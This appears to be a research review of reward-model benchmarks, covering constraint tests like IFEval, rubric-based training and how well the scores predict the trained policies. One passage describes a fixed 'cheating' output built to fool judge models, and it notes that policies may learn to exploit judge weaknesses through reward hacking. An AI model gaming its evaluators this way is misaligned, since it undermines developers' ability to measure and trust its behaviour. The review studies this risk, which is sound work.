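All eight dedicated reward models scored below 0.2. These scores aren't directly comparable with the human 0.755, because the people had a checklist and the reward models didn't. Every judge model in the table also scored lower without one. The fair comparison is within the right-hand column, where the best reward model's 0.133 is far below Gemini 3 Flash's 0.513 but above the 0.054 of Llama 3.3 70B, a much larger general model. Being a dedicated reward model therefore doesn't fully explain the low scores. Three of the eight are generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict, and they did no better than the others.

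Conflicts between the system prompt and the user's message lower the averages, because most models tend to favor the response that obeys the user. But the Skywork reward model scored only 0.153 on single messages, which have no such conflict.

Reliability also depends on the kind of constraint. With a checklist, judge models were most reliable on numbers and format. They were least reliable, and furthest below people, on style and on suitability for a situation. They were also much better at confirming that a response met a constraint than at catching a violation, although catching violations is more useful for selecting responses.

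To test whether their benchmark, IF-RewardBench, predicts anything useful, Wen and colleagues collected 300 new instructions from a chat service, sampled eight responses to each, and had each of 15 models pick the best. Annotators then counted how many constraints the chosen responses met. IF-RewardBench scores correlated with these results significantly more strongly than scores on earlier benchmarks did. In the published figures for overall assessment, IF-RewardBench puts 96 of the 105 possible pairs of models in the same order as the best-of-8 results, compared with 84 for Precise IF.

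Part of that advantage may exist because the same team labeled the 300 new instructions by the same procedure. The differences in outcome are also small. Llama 3.1 8B, whose rankings had zero correlation with the human labels, picked responses that met 79.6% of their constraints. The best model, GPT-5 mini, reached 85.7%, and the Skywork reward model reached 81.7%. Most responses already met most constraints, so better selection could add little.

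### Why one learned score counts badly

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, briefly explain results like these by noting that reward models learn from subjective preferences, so they tend to favor long, detailed responses and neglect properties that a program could verify. How this happens is partly inferred from the way reward models work.

Training data is a likely cause. Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 100 words, and a labeler sees one response of 98 words and another of 103. Few labelers would count the words. Most would choose the response that seemed more helpful, so the reward model would learn about helpfulness from that pair and nothing about the limit. Even when a labeler counts, the label records only which response the labeler chose.

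A word limit is also hard for a smooth score to represent. If the limit is 100 words, the reward should drop sharply at 101, and the position of this drop depends on the prompt. A general preference for long or short responses cannot capture that, which fits the near-chance result of the verbosity baseline in PPE.

Counting is another difficulty. A language model reads text as tokens, which may be whole words or fragments of words, and a conventional reward model produces its score in one pass over them, so it can't write down a running total as a judge model can when it reasons in text before giving its verdict. When Wen and colleagues switched off this reasoning, the correlation on constraint assessment fell from 0.422 to 0.284 for the open model GLM-4.6 and from 0.285 to 0.253 for Qwen-3-32B. These figures cover all kinds of constraints, so they support the explanation but don't isolate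 the effect of counting.

A reward model that outputs only a single score can still do this task. The Skywork reward model, with only 8 billion parameters and no written reasoning, beat Gemini 2.5 Pro on Precise IF. But most reward models of its size and larger scored more than 20 points lower, so ordinary preference training doesn't seem to produce this ability.

### Reward systems that run code

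A reward model doesn't have to count if it can hand the counting to a program. Peng and colleagues built a system called RewardAgent on this principle. It adds verdicts from other components to the score of an ordinary reward model:

$$r(x,y) = \lambda\, r_{\mathrm{RM}}(x,y) + \sum_{i \in A_x} w_i\, a_i(x,y)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the response, and $r_{\mathrm{RM}}$ is the ordinary reward, computed with ArmoRM. Each $a_i$ is the result from one checking component, $A_x$ is the set of components that suit the prompt, and $\lambda$ and the $w_i$ are weights, all set to 1.

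For a prompt with constraints, the system works as follows:

1. A language model, the router, reads the prompt and decides whether to check constraints, facts, both or neither.
2. A language model lists the constraints that the prompt states explicitly.
3. For each one, it writes a short Python program that takes a response and returns 1 for a pass or 0 for a fail. If the program crashes, the model sees the error message and repairs the code.
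4. The system runs the programs, and the share of constraints passed becomes the constraint verdict.
5. The system adds this verdict to ArmoRM's score.

Suppose a prompt sets a limit of 100 words, and ArmoRM gives 0.15 to a 130-word response and 0.12 to a 94-word one. ArmoRM alone would choose the longer response. Adding the constraint verdicts of 0 and 1 with equal weight brings the totals to 0.15 and 1.12, so the shorter response wins. With this weighting, the constraint check overrides ArmoRM whenever ArmoRM's scores are close together, even if the response ArmoRM scores higher is much better in other ways.

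To test the system, Peng and colleagues built a benchmark of 444 response pairs. They named it IFBench, but a later benchmark by Pyatkin and colleagues has the same name, so calling this one "the Peng et al. pair set" avoids confusion. To make each prompt, OpenAI's GPT-4o took a short user request and added three to five constraints on length, format, keywords, content or style, written as a sentence or two of ordinary prose. It then wrote eight responses to the prompt. The chosen response in each pair meets all the constraints, and the rejected one breaks at least one. An automated check assigned these labels, and no human confirmed them.

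The results depend on how many constraints the rejected response breaks:

| | Three or more (47 pairs) | Two (133 pairs) | One (264 pairs) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 72.3% | 66.2% | 59.5% | 62.8% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 87.2% | 68.4% | 56.1% | 63.1% |
| o3-mini as judge | 81.9% | 76.3% | 64.6% | 69.9% |
| RewardAgent with GPT-4o mini | 78.7% | 69.2% | 78.0% | 75.5% |

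The ordinary reward models do well when the rejected response breaks several constraints, perhaps because such a response looks careless in general. When the rejected response breaks only one, they are right less than 60% of the time. RewardAgent improves on them most in these cases. It shows no clear advantage on the 47 easiest pairs, though with so few pairs the standard error is about six points.

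RewardAgent uses a second language model as well as code, so the extra model might explain the gain. Peng and colleagues tested this by replacing the constraint checker with GPT-4o mini, which they asked to score the response directly. Accuracy fell from 75.5% to 60.4%, slightly below ArmoRM alone. The improvement therefore comes from writing and running the programs. Accuracy also fell in a version built on small open models, from 66.9% to 57.2%.

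Tools do not always help. RewardAgent's fact checker can use either a language model's own knowledge or a search engine. On JudgeBench, a set of response pairs in which one response contains an error, switching to the search engine lowered accuracy from 68.2% to 60.7%. Peng and colleagues suspect that irrelevant search results caused the drop, a problem that does not arise when a program counts words.

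Code has also become less necessary for a strong judge model. When Wen and colleagues tested models on the Peng et al. pair set in 2026, Gemini 3 Flash scored 80.2% by comparing the responses directly, higher than RewardAgent's score a year earlier. The Skywork reward model that had the top score on Precise IF in 2025 scored 62.8%, about the same as ArmoRM.

### If a program can already do the job

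RewardAgent's success raises an objection to testing reward models on constraints that a program can check. A developer can run the program on every response, and it will be more accurate and use less compute than any reward model, so it is unclear why we should test whether a reward model can imitate it.

The usual reply is that most constraints in real requests have no program that checks them. Some, such as a friendly tone, are matters of judgment. Others only look mechanical. Wen and colleagues give the example of a request for ten titles of no more than eight words each. A program can easily count the words, but it must first work out which parts of the response are titles. They also give the example of an instruction to bold every adjective that expresses a feeling.

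Even a plain word limit needs some interpretation outside a benchmark. IFEval stores the limit alongside the prompt, while a real user writes "keep it under a page or so". A system like RewardAgent has to detect the constraint and translate it into code, and it sometimes misses the constraint. When Peng and colleagues forced it to check constraints on every prompt in their pair set, instead of leaving the decision to the router, accuracy rose from 75.5% to 77.5%.

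This reply is a good argument for testing reward models on constraints that no program can check. PPE and Precise IF use program-checkable constraints, so the reply justifies those tests only if skill at judging such constraints carries over to constraints that programs can't check.

The data from Wen and colleagues offer some support for that. Precise IF and the overall assessment in IF-RewardBench put 91 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order. But the 15 models range from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 3 Flash, and newer and larger models tend to be better at most tasks, including these two. The results for the reward models alone are less encouraging. On Precise IF, which tests checkable constraints, the 8-billion-parameter Skywork model scored 64.4% and the 70-billion-parameter Llama-based one scored 38.8%. On IF-RewardBench, which has a broader mix of constraints, their correlations were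 nearly equal, at 0.133 and 0.124. This is only one pair of models, and IF-RewardBench also has longer conversations and more constraints per prompt, but it is the comparison that a developer choosing between two reward models would care about.

Another defense of these tests doesn't depend on the constraints being useful in themselves. In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a shorter account of their benchmark, Frick, Li and colleagues present the answer keys as a way to measure whether a reward model can tell similar responses apart and resist reward hacking, in which a policy earns high rewards without doing the task well. On this view, exceeding a word limit is a convenient error for testing whether the reward model detects it.

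Verifiable instruction following is a better stand-in for alignment when a reward model scores low than when it scores high. A reward model that often prefers responses that ignore an explicit instruction has a known weakness, even if it does well elsewhere. A high score is harder to interpret, because a developer could get one by training on pairs built with the same verifiers, much as policies learned IFEval's 25 constraint types. The weakness these tests expose is also the easiest to fix. A developer can add a word counter to the reward in an afternoon, but can't do the same for tone or suitability, where even judge models with a checklist fell furthest short of people.

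## Why constraint benchmarks became a usual score for policies trained with a reward model

A reward model that ranks responses well in a direct test may still train a poor policy, so researchers also test the policy itself. Many run it on IFEval or IFBench and report how many constraints it satisfies.

### The tests that six papers chose

Six papers from 2025 and 2026 each propose a way to score responses, train a policy on the scores and then test the policy. In all six, the score comes from a judge model that applies written criteria to the response.

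*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) introduced reinforcement learning from checklist feedback (RLCF). For each prompt, a language model writes a checklist of weighted yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the text contain 3 commas?" A judge model scores each response from 0 to 100 on every question. If a program can check the answer, RLCF averages the program's result with the judge's score. The response with the higher weighted average becomes the chosen response in a DPO pair.

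*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-RM, a reward model with two parts. One part writes a rubric for the prompt, and the other uses it to compare two responses. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces Rubric-ARM, which keeps this design but trains the two parts in turn by reinforcement learning, rewarding each part when the comparison matches a known preference.

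*Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents a general toolkit for grading with rubrics and uses the toolkit's scores as a reward. The other two papers try to improve the rubrics. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model writes bad responses that satisfy a rubric, and another repairs the rubric to catch them. The method in *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) adds a criterion only if responses that meet it turn out better than responses that don't.

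These are the tests that each paper ran on its trained policies:

| Method | Tests graded by a program | Tests graded mainly by a judge model |
|---|---|---|
| RLCF | IFEval | InFoBench, FollowBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| Rubric-RM | IFEval, IFBench | InFoBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench, HealthBench |
| Rubric-ARM | IFEval, IFBench | InFoBench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard, WildBench, Creative Writing Benchmark |
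| Autorubric | IFEval | held-out prompts from AdvancedIF |
| RubricArmor | none | BiGGen-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |
| Rubrics on Trial | none | BiGGen-Bench, AlpacaEval, Arena-Hard |

On AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, a judge model compares the policy's response with one from a fixed reference model, and the score is the policy's win rate. InFoBench, FollowBench and AdvancedIF test constraints, but many of these constraints concern content or style and need a judge.

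Four of the six papers used IFEval, all alongside at least one judge-graded test. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard each appear in five. Constraint benchmarks are therefore a common way to score a trained policy, but judge-graded chat tests are at least as common.

That claim rests on a small and narrow group of six papers, four of which used IFEval. *OpenRubrics* and the Rubric-ARM paper share most of their authors, and *Rubric Armor* and *Rubrics on Trial* share several, so the papers represent four research groups, of which three used IFEval. Even in a random sample, four out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 30% to 90%. This sample is not random, because all six papers work with rubrics or checklists, and researchers who train conventional reward models may choose benchmarks differently.

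### Seven reward signals, one starting policy

Xu and colleagues compare several reward signals on the same starting policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. Each row below shows a copy of that model after DPO training, using a different signal to choose the preferred responses. The IFEval column averages the four accuracy measures (strict and loose, by prompt and by instruction).

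| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 77.3 | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| UltraFeedback prompts | 74.6 | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Judge without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| ArmoRM | 76.0 | 83.5 | 50.8 | 37.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 76.4 | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |
| RLCF | 78.6 | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
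| Rubric-RM | 79.5 | 83.0 | 52.9 | 47.0 |
| Rubric-ARM | 80.4 | 83.7 | 57.8 | 47.1 |

ArmoRM and Skywork are conventional reward models. With the UltraFeedback prompts, a judge model rates four qualities, including helpfulness and truthfulness, and the average decides the preference. The method in the next row uses the same judge as RLCF and nearly the same prompt, but no checklist. The policy trained with it scored 3.4 points below RLCF's on IFEval and 8 points below on InFoBench, which suggests that the checklist and its programs account for most of RLCF's improvement.

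On the IFEval average, four of the seven signals made the policy worse. The RLCF paper concludes that ready-made reward models "help on InFoBench but hurt on IFEval". The policy trained with Skywork got worse only under strict scoring. Its strict prompt-level accuracy fell from 72.5% to 68.0%, while the loose version, which ignores bold marks and a stray first or last line, rose from 75.0% to 75.7%. Training with Skywork probably taught the policy to add formatting or an opening remark that made it fail the strict checks.

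The choice of test matters even more than the choice of measure. Skywork's policy beats RLCF's by more than eight points on AlpacaEval but trails it by two on IFEval, so which policy ranks higher depends on the test.

### How much of the spread is chance

The IFEval averages run from 74.6 to 80.4, a spread of 5.8 points. IFEval is a sample of 541 prompts from the endless number that someone could write, and another sample would give somewhat different scores. At 75% accuracy, the standard error is

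$$\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{541}} \approx 0.019$$

or about 1.9 points. The formula is for prompt-level accuracy, but the error of the four-measure average should be similar, because the measures rise and fall together.

If all seven trained policies were equally good and each had answered its own separate sample of 541 prompts, the best and worst scores would still differ by about 5 points on average. By that standard, a spread of 5.8 points is unremarkable, and the 3.1-point difference between Rubric-ARM and the starting policy could easily be due to chance.

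That standard is too harsh, because all the policies answered the same prompts and all began as the same model. A prompt that defeats one of them will usually defeat the others, so much of the luck in the choice of prompts cancels out when one score is subtracted from another. Only prompts on which two policies get different results affect the comparison. If the first policy alone passes $b$ prompts, the second alone passes $c$, and there are $n$ prompts in all, then

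$$\text{difference} = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad \text{standard error} \approx \frac{\sqrt{b+c-(b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

On strict prompt-level accuracy, Rubric-ARM raised the policy from 72.5% to 76.0%, a net gain of 19 prompts. Those 19 could have come about in different ways:

| Prompts gained | Prompts lost | Standard error of the difference | Gain in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37 | 18 | 1.4 points | 2.6 |
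| 64 | 45 | 1.9 points | 1.8 |
| Separate samples, no pairing | | 2.7 points | 1.3 |

The gain is hard to attribute to chance in the first case, but in the second it falls just short of the usual threshold of about two standard errors. The published percentages are the same in both cases, so readers can't tell from them which one happened.

Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen policy on rubric scores. Its scores on eight of nine IFEval instruction types improved or held steady, and punctuation constraints gained 4.5 points. They ran McNemar's test, the standard test for paired pass-or-fail results, and got a p-value of 0.28. Chance alone would produce a difference at least this large 28% of the time, so the result is not clear evidence that the training helped.

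Pairing removes only the variation that comes from the choice of prompts. Retraining the policy with a different random seed would also change its score, and estimating that variation takes several training runs for each reward signal.

### Cost

Constraint checks are far cheaper than human votes, which are also slow to collect. Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* that a new model typically waits weeks or months for enough votes on Chatbot Arena. But they also describe judge-graded benchmarks as cheap, and later prices support this. Rao and Callison-Burch spent about $12 on judging for an entire training run, in which the judge graded 12,800 responses (50 steps, 32 prompts per step and eight responses per prompt) at about a tenth of a cent each. At that rate, grading one response to each of IFEval's 541 prompts would cost about 50 cents.

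Checking constraints with a program saves very little money compared with using a cheap judge model, at least when the judge only has to grade short answers against a rubric. All four papers that used IFEval also paid for judge models, either to produce the rewards or to grade other tests. Cost helps explain why none of the six papers collected human votes on its policies, but it can't explain why four of them added a constraint test.

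### Reproducibility and borrowed scores

A word counter gives the same verdict in 2026 as it did in 2023, whereas a judge model's verdicts can change when a tester switches to a newer model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct appears in several of these papers, so its scores before any training can be compared:

| | RLCF paper | *Rubric Armor* | *Rubrics on Trial* |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval | 33.5 | 27.7 | 27.8 |
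| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 36.2 | 28.9 | 29.1 |
| Arena-Hard | 51.3 | 50.8 | 51.9 |
| Arena-Hard, adjusted for style | 42.8 | 53.5 | 53.4 |

The last two papers report similar scores, and both used GPT-4.1 as the judge. Their scores differ from the RLCF paper's by up to 11 points, nearly twice the whole spread on IFEval. The judge is the most likely cause, since AlpacaEval's usual judge is an older version of GPT-4, though different generation settings could also contribute.

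The gap between published and reproduced scores is smaller on InFoBench. When Liu and colleagues ran its official scripts, the starting policy scored 76.0 instead of the published 78.1, and the RLCF policy scored 81.5 instead of 84.1.

The little evidence available suggests that IFEval scores are more consistent between papers. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, tested the same model on 108 of the 541 IFEval prompts and got 71.2%. The RLCF paper reports 72.5% (strict) and 75.0% (loose) on all 541. With 108 prompts the standard error is 4.4 points, so both RLCF scores are within one standard error of 71.2%.

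Stable scores are also easy to reuse. The GPT-4 row in the RLCF paper's IFEval results matches, to the decimal, the scores that Zhou and colleagues published with the benchmark in 2023. Liu and colleagues then reused the RLCF paper's rows, and Xu and colleagues reused them again. All three papers contain the same small error. They give the average of Skywork's four IFEval scores as 76.0, but it is 76.4, as shown in the table above.

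Borrowing published scores saves a lot of work. A researcher with a new reward model can train one policy and compare it with half a dozen others, as long as they run it on the same tests. This is probably a strong reason benchmarks stay in use after an influential paper includes them. The same applies to judge-graded tests. Liu and colleagues also borrowed the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard rows, but those comparisons are fair only if the later paper uses the same judge.

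Borrowing a published average also makes the comparison less precise. A paired comparison needs the result for every prompt, which the average doesn't include, so the researcher has to use the larger standard error for separate samples, even though the policies answered the same prompts.

### Distrust of judge models

In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) say they chose IFEval to avoid judge models because such models favor their own output, longer answers and answers in a particular position. They trained language models only on text from before a given date, so that economists could test forecasts without leaking later information into them.

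They also cite the best-known failure of judge-graded tests. Zheng and colleagues submitted a "model" that returned the same text for every prompt. It reached a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, where the best verified model had 57.5%. It also scored 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, ahead of the best verified models on both.

Zheng and colleagues designed that text to exploit the judge. Fixed texts that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. The result is therefore weak evidence about the judge's error when it compares two ordinary chat models that weren't designed to exploit it. It is more worrying for policies trained with a judge model's scores, because training reinforces whatever the judge rewards and may lead a policy to exploit the judge's weaknesses without anyone intending it.

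Kelly and colleagues were not testing a reward model, and their motive doesn't easily apply to the papers that were. Those papers already get their rewards from judge models. In *Rubric Armor* and *Rubrics on Trial*, GPT-4.1-mini checked the criteria during training and GPT-4.1 graded the finished policies. If both models give higher scores to some style of answer, the policies would learn that style in training and get credit for it in evaluation. Both papers adjust the win rates for length and style, but this removes only part of the problem. A constraint test would have avoided it by using a grader without that bias.

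Xu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using Rubric-ARM as the reward, and reported the equally weighted average of IFEval, IFBench and AlpacaEval. It rose from 46.8 to 55.4. AlpacaEval gained nearly 16 points, IFBench 6.6 and IFEval 3.7, so most of the improvement came from the only test that uses a judge. A reader who distrusts the judge can ignore AlpacaEval and still see a gain, though a much smaller one.

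### Standard suites and leaderboards

Kelly and colleagues ran their tests with the LM Evaluation Harness, a free library that contains standard versions of many benchmarks. Because the library includes IFEval, researchers can easily add the benchmark to a paper, and two laboratories are more likely to run the same code.

In late 2026 Artificial Analysis was still ranking models on IFBench, and LLM Reference was still collecting IFEval scores. These public listings keep both benchmarks visible, but a separate ranking is a weaker endorsement than inclusion in a combined index, where the benchmark would affect a model's overall position.

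All this shows that the benchmarks are familiar and convenient, but not why researchers chose them. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard have had public leaderboards too. One advantage of IFEval for this kind of research is that a better reward model can still raise the scores. The top scores are close to the maximum, but the policies in these experiments are small and mostly score between 70% and 85%.

### What the papers mean by alignment

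If researchers treat instruction following and alignment as the same thing, a constraint benchmark is an obvious test of alignment, and the wording of these papers often blurs the two. The RLCF paper has "aligning language models" in its title, while its abstract claims an improvement in instruction following. Xu and colleagues include both PPE's IFEval pairs and Precise IF among the "widely used alignment benchmarks" they use to test their reward model.

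Elsewhere the same papers separate instruction following from alignment. Liu and colleagues put IFEval, InFoBench and IFBench under instruction following, and Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval and WildBench under "General Alignment Evaluation". Xu and colleagues call their version of the second group "Human Preference Alignment Evaluation", although a model does the judging. In both papers, alignment in this narrower sense means winning comparisons on everyday chat prompts. *Rubric Armor* and *Rubrics on Trial* checked their rubrics on response pairs about safety, but none of the six papers gave its trained policies a test devoted to honesty or avoiding harm.

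The wording could as easily be a result of the habit as a cause of it. A simpler explanation is that researchers use constraint tests when they train on explicit constraints, and all six papers fit this explanation. RLCF includes verifier programs in its reward. The training data for Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM includes pairs in which the chosen response passed every verifier and the rejected one did not. Rao and Callison-Burch trained on AdvancedIF, a set of prompts with complex instructions. The two papers without a constraint test trained on general chat prompts and used rubrics written by a language model, with no verifier programs.

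This makes the choice of test reasonable but also gives these methods an advantage on IFEval. Li and colleagues, who build preference pairs with verifiers and use no reward model, show how large such an advantage can be. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on pairs made from 433 of the IFEval prompts and tested it on the other 108. Its score rose from 71.2% to 90.7%, more than three times the gain from any reward signal in the Rubric-ARM comparison. On IFBench, which has different constraints, the same policy's score rose from 26.5% to 32.0%.

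## What constraint scores predict about a reward model

A developer who picks a reward model for its high constraint score usually hopes it will also select good responses, train a good policy, and recognize false or harmful answers. Malik et al. and Frick et al. each compared scores on their own benchmark with downstream results, and their published tables allow some further checks.

### Selecting the best of 16 responses

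The best-of-16 study by Malik and colleagues covered seven tasks: IFEval, two sets of math problems, a programming test, a set of hard reasoning problems, the PopQA trivia test, and AlpacaEval's chat prompts. The reward models' average results on these tasks correlate at 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship and 0 means none.

The overall figure hides differences between skills. The benchmark's Factuality section predicted task results best, and its math section was especially good at predicting results in math and programming. IFEval and PopQA results correlated more weakly with the benchmark and with results on the other tasks. Malik and colleagues infer that these two tasks have less in common with other skills. If so, a reward model that is good at picking responses that satisfy constraints may not be good at picking correct solutions.

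Another possible explanation for IFEval's weak correlations is that most reward models of that period were only slightly better than chance at IFEval pairs, so their results may have been too close together for any benchmark to predict.

The experiment also needed a policy as weak as Tulu 3 8B SFT. The researchers tried three stronger policies, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but too many of the policies' 16 responses were correct. If 15 of 16 responses are right, a random choice succeeds 94% of the time, and a perfect reward model can add only six percentage points. With those policies, even the downstream tasks no longer correlated with one another. The 0.87 therefore describes selection among a weak model's responses, where a reward model can help most.

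### Training with PPO

Malik and colleagues trained the reward models for their 17 PPO runs themselves, and averaged each policy's results over nine tasks. They included some deliberately bad reward models, trained on data with the preferences reversed.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Policy after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same lineage as the policy, similar training prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
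| The same, but deliberately poor | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Same lineage, different training prompts | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

In the first row, the reward models' benchmark scores differ by 19 points, while the scores of the policies trained with them differ by about one point. The best policy came from a reward model that scored 55.6 on the benchmark. All three Llama-based reward models had the lineage problem described earlier, and changing the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy did not fix it.

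The spread in the first row may be narrow partly because the researchers tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model. A developer who can do only one run might see larger differences.

The bad reward models have a large influence on any correlation calculated from these runs:

| Correlation of RewardBench 2 score with | All 17 reward models | Without the two worst |
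|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 result | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| Policy after PPO | 0.72 | −0.31 |

The two worst reward models scored 21.9 and 6.1, below the 25 expected from random choice, and no developer would use them. Without them, the benchmark still predicts best-of-16 results fairly well, but its correlation with PPO results becomes negative. The negative correlation comes mainly from the Llama-based models, so it reflects the mismatch in lineage and doesn't mean that better ranking harms training.

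The same is true of other benchmarks. Across these 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 and the answer-key part of PPE have a correlation of 0.95, but neither benchmark predicted the weak PPO results of the Llama-based models.

These figures concern the whole benchmark. Scores on Precise IF, its constraint part, can be found for some of the 17 reward models by matching training settings and overall scores across the paper's appendix. Six reward models from the first row scored from 31.2% to 41.2% on Precise IF. The lowest-scoring of the six led to a policy average of 60.2 and the highest-scoring to 60.1. Two of the Llama-based models scored higher on Precise IF, at 44.4% and 45.0%, but led to lower policy averages of 54.5 and 56.4.

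Precise IF scores therefore did not help in choosing among these reward models. But the scores spanned only ten points, which is a small range for a test with a standard error of about four points, and a gain in instruction following might not show up in an average over nine tasks. The judge models that reached 70% to 80% on Precise IF in 2026 are also far outside the range of this experiment.

### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

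In the Chatbot Arena experiment by Frick and colleagues, the math answer key was the best of the five at predicting the trained policies' ratings.

Their tables of accuracies and ratings allow a direct calculation for each test:

| Reward model's accuracy on | Correlation with the policy's rating |
|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 0.75 |
| Human votes, all prompts | 0.71 |
| Human votes, instruction-following prompts | 0.64 |
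| Average of the five answer keys | 0.60 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.49 |
| MBPP-Plus (programming) | 0.41 |
| IFEval | 0.16 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.15 |

IFEval is close to the bottom, and scoring the same responses in other ways doesn't change this. The correlation is 0.07 for the best-of-K score and 0.22 for the area under the ROC curve.

With only nine reward models, the 95% confidence intervals are wide, running from about −0.56 to 0.74 for IFEval's correlation and from about 0.17 to 0.94 for MATH's. The intervals overlap, so the data can't establish that MATH is the better predictor. MATH's correlation does depend less on any single reward model. It stays at 0.6 or above whichever model is left out, whereas leaving out Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B changes IFEval's from 0.16 to −0.17.

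The gap between the two instruction-following rows may come from how the better response was chosen, which was by a program in one row and by a person in the other. A person who votes on a response to "explain this in 100 words" can consider the explanation as well as the word count. A reward model that agrees with such votes may therefore have learned more of what users care about. The comparison also favors the human votes, because they come from the same website as the ratings they predict, and its users probably have similar tastes.

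Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's accuracy in its worst categories mattered more than its average accuracy. They divided the human votes into six categories, including coding, math and instruction following, and tried different ways of combining the six accuracies. The correlation with the policies' ratings rose to 0.80 when they gave most weight to each reward model's worst categories. They suggest that a policy can exploit any weakness during training. This supports treating a low constraint score as a warning, though their instruction-following category measured accuracy with human votes, not verifiers.

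The choice of reward models also limits the study. The researchers picked popular models with high scores on the original RewardBench, which they expected to be the hardest to tell apart. Among these nine, RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. A benchmark that separates good reward models from bad ones may be of little use for ranking the good ones.

### Constraints, factual errors and harmful requests

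If constraint scores are to stand in for alignment, reward models that do well on constraints should also tend to prefer truthful answers and suitable refusals. RewardBench 2 has separate scores for these skills. The correlations below are between Precise IF and the other five parts of the benchmark, across two groups of reward models in the paper. The first group is the 21 leading models, and the second is 18 models that Malik and colleagues trained themselves, the best from each combination of base model and training data. Two models are in both groups.

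| Correlation of Precise IF with | 21 leading models | 18 models trained by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Math | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Factuality | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Ties (questions with several right answers) | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Focus (on-topic answers) | −0.10 | 0.48 |
| Safety | −0.19 | 0.46 |

Among the leading models, only Math scores correlate clearly with Precise IF scores. The 95% confidence intervals for the Factuality and Safety correlations both include zero, and both correlations depend heavily on one model. Without Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which scores very high in nearly every category, the Factuality correlation drops to 0.03 and the Safety correlation to −0.51.

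A list of top scorers also restricts the range of skill, which tends to weaken correlations. If two skills had a correlation of 0.6 among all reward models, the correlation would be about 0.35 in a group with half the usual spread in one of the skills. Selecting models by their average score can even make a correlation negative, because a model that is poor at one skill makes the list only if it is strong elsewhere. The model with the lowest Precise IF score on the list, 35.0%, made it because it scored 92.2% on Safety and 91.3% on Focus. The −0.19 correlation is therefore poor evidence that skill with constraints comes at the expense of safety.

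The second group doesn't have this problem, since many of its models were too weak to make the list of leading models. Its Safety correlation is positive, but its Precise IF scores have a standard deviation of 4.2 points, hardly more than the 3.8 points that chance would produce if every model had the same skill and answered a separate set of 160 prompts. All the models answered the same prompts, so chance explains less of the spread than this comparison implies, but it still makes every correlation in the column less reliable.

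A change of training data gives a more concrete picture. Malik and colleagues trained reward models from Tulu 3 8B SFT on two collections of preference pairs. These are the best results with each:

| Training data | Precise IF | Factuality | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu preference pairs | 35.6 | 74.3 | 81.1 |
| Skywork preference pairs | 37.5 | 62.9 | 88.0 |

With the Skywork pairs, the reward model was 11 points worse at detecting factual errors and 7 points better on safety. Its Precise IF score changed by only 1.9 points, or three prompts. A developer who tested only constraints would have considered the two reward models equal.

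The base model also affects the scores. Reward models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct were strong in math regardless of training data, but two of the three had the lowest Precise IF scores in the group. This partly explains why the high correlation with Math among leading models disappears in the second column.

### Why accurate ranking may not help in training

Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the rewards, so a ranking test should predict its results fairly well. Reinforcement learning also depends on the sizes of the rewards and on which responses the policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) identifies one factor that ranking tests don't measure, reward variance, which is how much the rewards differ across a policy's responses to the same prompt.

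A simple case shows why it matters. Suppose a policy satisfies a constraint with probability $p$, and the reward model scores passing responses higher than failing ones by $\delta$. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds that the policy passes, which training can adjust. Then

$$\text{reward variance} = p(1-p)\,\delta^2, \qquad \frac{d(\text{average reward})}{d\theta} = p(1-p)\,\delta$$

The second expression is the slope that training follows. If $\delta$ is 0.01, the reward model ranks every pair correctly, but at $p = 0.5$ the slope is only 0.0025. A reward model with a gap of 1 that gets the order wrong on one prompt in ten has a slope of 0.25 on the other nine. Even after subtracting the harm on the tenth, the policy would at first improve about 80 times as fast. Some training algorithms rescale the rewards, which removes much of this difference.

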